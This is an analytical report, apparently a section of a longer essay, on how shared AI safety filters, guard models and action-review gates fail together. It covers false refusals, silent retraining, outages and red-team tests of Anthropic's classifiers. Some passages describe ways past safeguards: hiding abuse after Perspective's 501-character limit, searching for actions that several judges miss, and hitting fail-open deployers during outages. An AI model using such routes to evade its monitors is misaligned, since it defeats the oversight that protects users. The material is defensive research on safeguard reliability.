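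With the guard model included, 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six added anything.

The safeguards did add false refusals. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts without any safeguard, and adding a single safeguard brought the total to between 8 and 39. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. If their refusals had been independent, the expected number would have been 81, so the overlap lowered this count. But the complete stack refused 83. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, it refused 398.

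The stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The system prompt alters what the model reads and the wrapper alters the user's message, so together they can cause refusals that neither would cause by itself. Two ordinary classifiers that judge the original message without changing it shouldn't interact like this, so testing them separately should give a better estimate of their combined false alarms.

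### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers counted joint failures long before AI filters existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 separately written programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. Students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because using the same set might have removed mistakes that the programs shared.

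The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Even so, on some cases, eight programs failed at once. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original claim was fairly modest. In the passage Ganssle quotes on his blog, Knight and Leveson reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem the students had worked on.

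Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million random cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

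Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too large when the points lie almost in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agent systems. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

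Redundancy still helped despite the overlap. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their three programs had the geometry mistake.

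A broader test had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

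These percentages don't carry over directly to filters, because two wrong programs can outvote a right one in a group of three, whereas any one of three filters can stop a message by itself. The experiments on code are more useful as a warning that filters from different suppliers may still fail together. Using different models reduced the overlap in mistakes, but programs written by different companies' agents still shared a large part of their mistakes.

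### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Researchers have found similar overlaps in language models' wrong answers to test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. In one dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. They gave the same answer to 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

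Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Ghanem describes a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. If filters follow the same pattern, those built on stronger models will miss less, but a larger share of their remaining misses will coincide.

Better base models could still be worth using even if they make filters' failures more correlated. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages and have a φ of 0.3. Then 3.7% of harmful messages get past both. If better base models cut each miss rate to 4% but doubled φ to 0.6, only 2.5% would get past both. A deployer who chose filters for their low correlation alone would pick the first pair and let more harmful messages through.

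Agreement on wrong answers also differs from the joint miss rate, which is how often two filters both miss a harmful message. A test question can have several wrong answers, but a filter that only allows or blocks can get a harmful message wrong only by allowing it. Two filters that both miss a message therefore always agree, so the joint miss rate is the useful measure.

The two measures can differ widely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. If the models had been filters and the questions harmful messages, blocking every message that at least one filter flagged would have stopped almost all of them,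 though probably with many false alarms.

### From one stack to many deployers

All of these experiments ran different components on the same tests, as if one deployer had installed them together. None observed a large group of deployers. The results can still suggest what deployers would gain by choosing different filters, because the formula for joint misses is the same whether the two filters belong to one company or two.

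The table applies Yang's counts to two deployers whose agents propose the same harmful action. It again uses the more generous count, in which a review counts as a catch.

| Gates used by the two deployers | Both miss the action | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus at both | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Opus at one, Haiku at the other | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Opus at one, rules at the other | 1.3% | 22.7% |

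Choosing a different judge halves the chance that both deployers fail, but makes it about 50% more likely that at least one does. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm.

The overlap between judges matters more when there are more deployers. In Yang's main test, 19 of the 560 harmful actions got past all four judges on the stricter count. If 100 deployers were spread across those four judges, about 3.4% of harmful actions would therefore get past all 100, compared with 10.9% if everyone used Opus. Cutting the chance of total failure to about a third is worthwhile, but the reduction would be much larger if the judges failed independently. Multiplying their four miss rates gives a chance of only about 0.03%.

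These calculations assume that every deployer runs its judge exactly as Yang did, with the same instructions and no other context. Real deployers would write their own instructions, which alone could change some verdicts. When Yang had the Claude judges assess actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 10% and 16% of their verdicts changed. Two deployers with the same language model might therefore share fewer misses than the first row of the table implies. Deployers who call one moderation service with the same text and settings are less likely to get different verdicts.

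An attacker could make joint failures more common by looking for actions that get past several judges at once. Their frequency also depends on the traffic, since deployers whose users write in different languages or ask for different things won't all face the same hard cases.

Yang's judges were general-purpose language models, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had only one guard model, so neither study measured how often two guard models or two moderation services miss the same message. The closest evidence is Young's finding that at least seven of ten guard models misjudged the same prompts about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. That count includes false alarms as well as misses, and it isn't broken down by pair.

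Ghanem recommends measuring joint failures separately for each type of fault and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes, since two systems may fail together on one type and not on another. For shared filters, this could mean testing pairs of guard models and moderation services on each hazard category. Finding out how often real deployers fail together would also require sending the same harmful test messages to many live applications and recording which messages got through all of them.

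## Cases from deployed services: closure, silent changes, false alarms and outages

The experiments described so far ran filters side by side on prepared test items. Deployed services can also fail when their operators retrain a model, change a rule or close the service. The longest public record comes from Perspective API, a free moderation service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Software sends it a short text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for how "toxic" the text is.

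### One scorer behind many comment sections

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Its timing also helped, since a 2017 German law required platforms to remove clearly illegal content and manual moderation didn't scale.

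Researchers also adopted Perspective, partly because other researchers already had, and using the same scorer made their results comparable. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard without necessarily being the best tool. In real-world tests, it detected hate speech poorly but still did better than academic classifiers, so a newspaper choosing between them would probably have been right to pick Perspective. Many individually sensible choices like this left a large part of online moderation dependent on one company's model.

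### A score that changed without notice

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, because slurs and coded insults change. But users couldn't pin a version and had no changelog. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text prompts that the service had scored earlier. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models ranked by the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used suite of evaluations. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for a difference between the models.

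Almost 98% of the changed labels moved in the same direction, so this was a shift in the scores and not just random noise. Such a shift can change which posts cross a fixed threshold. The forum software company Discourse offers a Perspective plugin that can warn people before they post something toxic, and suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for the warning. If retraining lowered an insult's score from 0.88 to 0.80, the insult would no longer trigger a warning on any forum using the suggested threshold, even though no moderator had changed the settings.

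The rescoring can't show whether the later version was worse, because fewer toxic labels could mean fewer false alarms, more misses or both. The benchmark also differs from the comments newspapers receive, so the 49% doesn't measure how far flags fell on real sites.

### Errors that every user inherited

In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because it named an identity. Jigsaw published this result and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Hartmann and colleagues describe this response as rare for a commercial provider. Later studies still found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs.

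The service also scored text inconsistently across languages. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so any threshold between those scores would have stopped only the English version. A deployer could have set a separate threshold for Hindi, but a threshold of 0.10 would probably have flagged a lot of harmless text as well. German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages.

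Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Talas and Hutchings reported in 2023 and that the published documentation left out. Someone could therefore have put abuse at the end of a long, polite comment and got it past any site that submitted comments whole. Deployers who knew about the limit could have closed this gap by splitting comments into short pieces.

Outsiders could measure biases such as the over-flagging of a dialect, but they couldn't tell whether these came from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw, because Jigsaw didn't document who had labelled the training data. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let labellers call a comment toxic if only one of those conditions held.

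### The same classifier as filter and examiner

Perspective also influenced language models that never called it after they were deployed. Google, DeepMind and Cohere used it, or pipelines related to it, to remove toxic text from training data. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by how they used Perspective, 29 filtered training data with it and 61 evaluated language models with it.

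Using Perspective both to filter training data and to score the finished model can hide the filter's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flags text in African-American English, the filter removes more of that text, and the model learns less about how speakers of the dialect write. The score won't reveal this loss, and a model that avoids the dialect might even score better.

A similar problem affects classifiers trained on labels from Perspective. Suppose Perspective labels 1,000 comments and gets 100 of them wrong. If researchers treat those labels as the truth, a new classifier that copies every mistake scores 100%, while one that judges every comment correctly scores 90%. The researchers would choose the copy, and its users would get Perspective's errors without using Perspective itself.

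The studies of dialect bias and the published accounts of filtering make this loop plausible, but they don't show how large its effect is. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their review of the literature. Developers also use other filters and tests, which would reduce Perspective's influence.

### Closure, and where the users are going

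Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that the company won't offer direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas after February 2026.

Users of a closing service get some warning, unlike in an outage, but the service won't come back. Each deployer has to choose a replacement and set new thresholds, because a score of 0.85 from another classifier won't mean the same thing. Researchers will no longer be able to rerun old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that people can compare a successor with it, but this doesn't provide scores for new comments. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Deployers who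 run a guard model themselves don't face this risk, since they keep the weights even if the maker stops supporting it.

Some replacements would recreate the old dependence. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reproduces Jigsaw's concept of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. With OpenAI's free moderation service, the host would again choose the model. Guard models such as Llama Guard let deployers write their own policy, though Hartmann and colleagues warn that people rarely carefully record which version of a policy prompt they used.

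Some users are moving to general-purpose language models. In a Discourse support thread, someone posted the closure notice, asked whether to switch to a language model, and was told yes. An earlier reply had recommended an AI feature that forums can adapt to their own rules. Another participant complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community and was told to try a newer version, which would move that forum from one Google service to another. One thread isn't enough to show how common such moves are, and neither Jigsaw nor Hartmann and colleagues give figures on where Perspective's users have gone.

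The move might still reduce concentration somewhat. Forums that write their own instructions for different models will get less uniform verdicts than forums that all use one scorer, and no single closure would affect them all. But their misses may overlap more than this variety suggests. In Yang's test, language models from different companies missed many of the same harmful actions, though they were judging agents' behaviour rather than insults.

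### A check that changes which model answers

Deployers chose to use Perspective, but OpenAI's cybersecurity checks are provider-side classifiers that come with the model. OpenAI introduced the version described here for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 5 February 2026). The model was the first OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a rating for which the company's own rules require extra safeguards.

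According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at cyber tasks. Because the user still gets an answer, a false alarm can look like a temporary drop in the model's quality, which makes it harder to recognise than a refusal.

OpenAI acknowledges that the classifiers may flag legitimate work, and asks users to report mistakes. It expects the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but doesn't give a number. Even one in a thousand would be 10,000 out of every ten million requests. Affected users could regain access to the newer model by joining OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which requires individuals to verify their identity. OpenAI also planned to judge most traffic request by request instead of restricting whole accounts.

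At first, users could easily miss the switch. The name of the model that answered appeared in the request logs, but only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber posted a log on 12 February that showed GPT-5.2 had completed a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber had investigated because the tool had become slower and felt different. The log fits OpenAI's description of rerouting but doesn't include the reason for it, so it isn't proof of a false alarm.

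A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that "false triggers" were locking people out. The same post repeated a notice that the rest of OpenAI's coding products would get warnings about rerouting later. Such complaints show that some users blamed the classifier, but they don't show how often those users were right.

Later checks delay answers instead. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an additional automated check while the user waits, then either continues the answer or withholds it. The current request can trigger this check, and so can many recent requests that the system flags as risky. In the second case, the check may run on everything the account sends to those models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI says these restrictions can apply across ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so a false alarm about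 someone's code could slow down an unrelated conversation.

In the earlier probability model, each message had an independent chance of error. But when a classifier uses past activity, a few mistaken flags can affect many later requests from the same person. Errors then cluster in time as well as across deployers.

### Flags that reach other companies' users

OpenAI's checks also affect people who use its models through other companies' products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 9 February that GPT-5.3-Codex was rolling out in GitHub, VS Code and Cursor, a code editor from another company, as thezvi records in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Later that month, at least two Cursor users complained of repeated flags. One of them had only been doing routine work, such as restarting programs on their own computer. That user saw a message in Cursor that OpenAI had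 flagged the request as potential high-risk cybersecurity activity, and complained to Cursor, which presumably could do little except pass the complaint on.

The effect can be larger for companies that build on OpenAI's API. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity if the customer's traffic exceeds certain thresholds for suspicious activity. If the customer includes an end-user identifier with each request, OpenAI may be able to restrict only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

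A hypothetical deployer has 2,000 users, each with a 0.1% chance per month of being wrongly flagged often enough to exceed the threshold. With identifiers, about two users a month would lose access. Without them, any one user could cut off all 2,000, and the chance of that happening in a month would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The classifier would be equally accurate in both cases. The real risk could be far lower, but OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or false alarm rate needed to estimate it.

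OpenAI runs additional checks on individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. If these customers stream answers, an error from a check can arrive partway through, so their software has to handle incomplete answers.

### A faulty update to an action gate

Codex also has an action gate, separate from the cyber classifiers. When a user turns it on, a second AI agent reviews certain actions, such as running a command or changing a file, before the main agent carries them out. The reviewer returns a risk score, a risk level and its reasons (Vaughan, 2026, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*).

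A series of wrong denials stops an agent's work, while a single one is only a nuisance. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a denial comes with an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route, and that Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within a rolling window of 50 reviewed actions. If the reviewer wrongly denied 5% of actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least ten denials in 50 actions would be less than 1 in 1,000. If it wrongly denied 30%, the chance would be about 96%. An update that makes the reviewer much stricter could therefore mean that the agent rarely finishes long tasks.

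Something like this may have happened in July 2026. Version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool came out on 9 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that the release gave the reviewer new instructions, and the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads of code to developers' own private repositories as data theft. On 13 July, OpenAI released a version that restored the earlier instructions.

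The rollback is better documented than its cause. The OpenAI release note that Vaughan quotes mentions restoring the earlier review policy after "a prompting regression", but doesn't mention false alarms. Tech Dev Notes' summary of the 9 July version doesn't mention the reviewer at all. The claim that uploads were wrongly blocked therefore rests on Vaughan's account, and neither source gives the number of people affected. The four days between releases don't show how long each user had the problem, because people install updates at different times.

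Vaughan argues that a safety filter controlled by written instructions is fragile, because an edit meant to catch one kind of action can change how the filter classifies others. This seems right, although retraining an ordinary classifier can also have this effect, as Perspective's users found. Testing a new version on routine actions, or releasing it to a few users first, could catch some of these mistakes.

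### When the filter doesn't answer

A filter can also fail by returning no verdict. The deployer's software then has to either let traffic through unchecked (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). The table compares the two using the earlier example of Llama Guard 4 and 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Filter working | Outage, fail-open | Outage, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items allowed | 31 | 100 | 0 |
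| Harmless items blocked | 1,089 | 0 | 9,900 |

Failing open roughly triples the number of harmful items that get through. Failing closed stops them all but shuts down the application. Which is better depends on what the application does. A forum that waits for a score before showing each comment might reasonably fail open, because moderators can delete an insult later. Failing closed makes more sense for an agent that can delete files, since the user can retry a blocked command but may not be able to recover the data. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when the review of those actions is unavailable. According to Vaughan, Codex's own reviewer also fails closed, denying any action whose review times out.

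A fail-closed filter also makes the application less reliable. If a model and a hosted filter are each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent, both are available 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime rises from just under 9 hours a year to about 17.5. If the filter fails open, the application stays at 99.9%, but it runs unfiltered for almost 9 hours a year.

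The model and the filter may not fail independently. If one company hosts both and they always go down together, adding the filter causes no extra downtime. Here a common cause of failure helps the deployer, because the filter is never down while the model is working.

As with misses, sharing a filter doesn't change each deployer's expected downtime, but it means they all lose the filter at the same time. An attacker who learns of an outage, perhaps from a public status page, can then skip finding a bypass and try every deployer that fails open.

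Detailed public accounts of outages in moderation services are hard to find, but a model outage illustrates how the effects spread. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) reported that intermittent errors at another company, the upstream provider of GPT-5.3-Codex, were causing failed or interrupted responses for some of GitHub's users. GitHub automatically rerouted traffic to reduce the impact and told users that they could avoid the problem by choosing another model. It declared the incident resolved 76 minutes after reporting that the errors were continuing. A filter outage could spread to users in the same way, but few applications let users choose a different filter.

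The best-known case of a protective component failing everywhere at once comes from computer security. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose software defends companies' computers against attacks, distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world, including those of airlines, hospitals and banks. The customers had separate computers and staff, but the same update reached them within a short time. Many machines needed repair by hand, even after CrowdStrike withdrew the update. Deployers who call a hosted filter should usually recover more easily, because their applications can resume once the host fixes the fault. The comparison fits best where a filter updates automatically and the application can't run without it.

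### Misses that nobody reports

All these cases became known because somebody had a reason to complain or investigate. Developers notice immediately when a command is blocked, and an outage interrupts people's work. But someone who gets a harmful answer past a filter often wanted that answer, and so has a reason not to report it.

The difference could badly distort the public record. At the rates in the table, a working filter raises 1,089 false alarms and misses 31 harmful items. If one in a hundred wrongly blocked users complains, the false alarms will produce about 11 complaints. The misses may produce none, even though some of them could do far more damage than a delayed answer. A large number of complaints about overblocking is therefore poor evidence that a filter errs mostly by overblocking.

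Even when a miss causes visible harm, investigators may not trace it to the shared filter. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, its maker will probably look first at the model that wrote the answer and may fix the problem there. A second company whose chatbot gives similar advice may do the same, and neither company's incident report would then mention a shared failure. The companies would discover that the same filter had allowed both answers only if they compared records, and some hosted filters return too little information for that.

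The public record is also skewed towards criticism of services that disclose more. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own tests for bias. The lack of a comparable record for closed competitors doesn't mean that they made fewer mistakes.

Researchers found many of Perspective's known misses by deliberately looking for them, for example by comparing its scores for the same insult in two languages or testing it on hate speech that avoids obvious slurs. The 501-character limit is perhaps the clearest warning. It applied to every site that sent Perspective a long comment, yet a moderator who found abuse past the limit would have seen only one missed comment.

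## The case for concentrating effort on a few filters

A deployer that stops using a shared filter needs a replacement, and the replacement may well be worse. A good filter is expensive to build and test but cheap to offer to one more customer. If 100 deployers divide their money among 100 filters, each filter may get too little data, testing and repair. The same money could pay for one filter that misses far less, and that improvement might be worth more than the protection of having filters that fail separately.

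### What a good filter costs

Very little of the cost of building a filter is computing. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small guard model from Astroware AI that checks an answer while the language model is still writing it. Training the English version took under six hours on two H100 chips, which would cost about $34 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. More work went into the data, which consists of 584,575 labelled responses, including 106,043 that the developers built specifically to correct the first version's mistakes.

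Finding the right correction took several attempts. The developers reviewed 3,107 errors from an intermediate version and judged about two-thirds of them to be the model's mistakes. The rest came from wrong benchmark labels or disagreements about policy. In one early attempt, they relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false alarm rate but cut recall by 17 points, because the filter began to treat whole topics as harmless. Pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt worked better, because the filter then had to classify the answer rather than the topic. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. A deployer with one engineer could pay for the computing but probably wouldn't have the staff time for this much review.

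That score is about the same as those of Alibaba's much larger Qwen3Guard models, so building a good filter may not require a huge company. But Lenin and colleagues used errors from the same six benchmarks to design their corrections, and chose the thresholds on those benchmarks too. On one of the six, the finished model still missed 30% of harmful responses.

Most developers now train on far more examples than they did in 2023. The table combines the training sizes that Wu and colleagues list with the F1 scores from their test.

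| Guard model | Year | Training samples | F1, users' prompts | F1, models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 2023 | 13,997 | 39.9 | 24.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2024 | 10,500 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 86,759 | 86.4 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 2025 | 514,617 | 86.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 2025 | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 82.6 |
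| Octopus 14B | 2026 | 200,000 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 2026 | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 |

The models trained on the most data tend to score highest, but they also differ in base model and labelling method. Wu and colleagues compare YuFeng-XGuard with Qwen3Guard, which share a base model, and call the apparent benefit of more data suggestive, not causal. WildGuard, trained on a sixth as much data as NVIDIA's model, did about as well on prompts.

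Sample counts can also exaggerate the effort that goes into a filter. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports 54.1 million training samples, but its developers paired the same text with several questions and added reworded copies of many harmful examples. In Lenin and colleagues' comparison, the model scores slightly below Qwen3Guard on responses.

Every added language brings more work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used separate translation instructions for each of its 46 languages, covering script, formality and loanwords. Other methods take less work. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages by similarity and trained on only 13 of them. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) describes a guard trained on 1,000 examples.

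Those 1,000 examples came from four public datasets, including Aegis and WildGuard's, that other teams had already paid to collect and label. Cheap filters are therefore possible partly because their developers share data that was expensive to produce. If a hundred deployers each built a filter this way, they would save money, but their filters would come largely from the same sources and might miss many of the same things.

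Running a filter is also cheaper per conversation at scale. On one H100, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 22.2 milliseconds to check the next token of a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers at once. A host with enough traffic can therefore spread the cost of a chip over about 60 times as many conversations as a deployer with only one in progress.

### Whose definition of harm

Concentration could also impose one company's idea of harm on everyone. Lenin and colleagues attributed 18% of the errors they reviewed at least partly to policy disagreements, where the filter and the benchmark had different standards for what counts as harmful. More testing can't settle these disagreements. *Shieldstral* gives the example of text that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health platform.

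Its developers' answer is to let deployers share the model but set their own policies. A deployer writes a question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a score. The model reached an F1 score of 91.3 on unfamiliar categories, although the developers generated that test with language models. Deployers would still share the model's blind spots in understanding language, but they could disagree about what to block.

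Provider-side classifiers usually leave deployers less choice. This matters less when the filter covers only harms nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as help with making chemical weapons, than when it screens for insults or sexual content.

### Testing that one deployer couldn't afford

Anthropic has published unusually detailed test figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, provider-side classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates training examples from the list, so Anthropic can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating more examples.

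*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to make a protected Claude model answer ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for success. According to Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, 183 of them took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a likely range of 3,200 to 7,400. At an assumed $50 an hour, that labour would cost $236,000, or $2,360 each if 100 deployers shared the cost.

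None of the participants found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. But they attacked a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained more practical classifiers and tested them with automated attacks. The protected model refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

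Testing continued with a public challenge in February 2025, in which participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours sending about 300,000 messages. One of them got through all eight levels within six days (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's *testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another round that May. The British and American government institutes for AI testing and the research group FAR.AI have also attacked versions of the system. A small deployer's private filter is unlikely to attract such testers.

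Further tests revealed weaknesses, and Anthropic rebuilt the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares its version of the earlier design with the new one.

| | Earlier design | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
| Production requests refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Attempts by human testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
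| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |

Most of the compute saving comes from checking traffic in two stages. A probe of the model's activations, which takes almost no compute, screens every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier that takes more compute, and the system combines the two scores. On attacks, the probe's scores differed more from the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores differed from each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A single shared filter can therefore contain some variety, much like the ensembles Hedden and Raghavan proposed for hiring. Deployers who reach a model only through its provider's API can't build such a probe because they can't access the model's activations.

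Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The extra computation fell sharply by either measure, from 23.7% to about 1% in Anthropic's announcement.

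The evidence of greater robustness is promising but limited. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but that doesn't prove that none exists. They also found none in the ordinary test of one of the intermediate designs, but experts working outside the bounty programme later found some in that design.

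Even so, few deployers have the scale this testing required. Human testers made about 1.7 million attempts across the four designs. Measuring refusals also takes a lot of traffic. A deployer with 10,000 harmless requests a month would expect about seven refusals from the earlier design and five from the new one, a difference too small to tell the two designs apart.

### Who pays for improvement

A company whose customers have nowhere else to go might stop improving its filter. Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep improving its own, because the first system made its models more expensive to run and annoyed customers with refusals. These pressures encourage a company to reduce running costs and false alarms. They do less to reduce misses, because the harm from a miss often falls on people who aren't customers. Anthropic did work on misses, but its published safety policy gave it an additional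 reason to do so that other hosts might lack.

The table of eight open guard models suggests that competition among them is active. That competition could push developers to pursue high scores on public benchmarks instead of good results on deployers' own traffic. Young's results on new prompts suggest that many models do much worse on such traffic.

Sharing can also weaken deployers' incentive to test. Suppose a $20,000 test would find a blind spot that costs each of 100 deployers $1,000. The test is worth $100,000 to the group, but no deployer would pay for it alone. A deployer with a private filter at least can't assume that somebody else is testing it. Pooling works only if the host, an insurer or a group of deployers collects the money and pays testers.

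### How long a blind spot lasts

A filter's miss rate on the day of a test also leaves out how quickly somebody repairs it. Once a blind spot exists, a deployer's exposure lasts for

time to detect + time to fix + time to adopt the fix

Sharing a filter can greatly shorten the wait before someone reports a blind spot. Suppose each deployer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day that someone notices the blind spot and reports it. A deployer with its own filter would wait 1,000 days on average. With 100 deployers reporting to one host, the first report would arrive after about 10 days. Both waits could be much longer in practice, since people seldom report misses.

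The last term, adoption time, differs most between hosted and downloaded filters. If the fix takes 14 days and a host applies it for everyone at once, total exposure in this example is about 24 days. If deployers instead run downloaded weights, and half of those still on the old version update every 90 days, adoption adds another 130 days on average, for a total of about 154. Any deployers who never update remain exposed indefinitely.

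Some evidence suggests that old guard models stay in use for a long time. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, but Cloudflare still listed it as the model behind Guardrails in late August 2026. Mozilla.ai's wrapper supports Llama Guard 3 but excludes Llama Guard 4, because the newer model needs image-processing software that the wrapper doesn't include. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 8B as Meta's latest public guard, although Llama Guard 4 came out in 2025. These examples don't show how many deployers still use older models, and some may have stayed with version 3 because it did better than version 4 in most outside tests.

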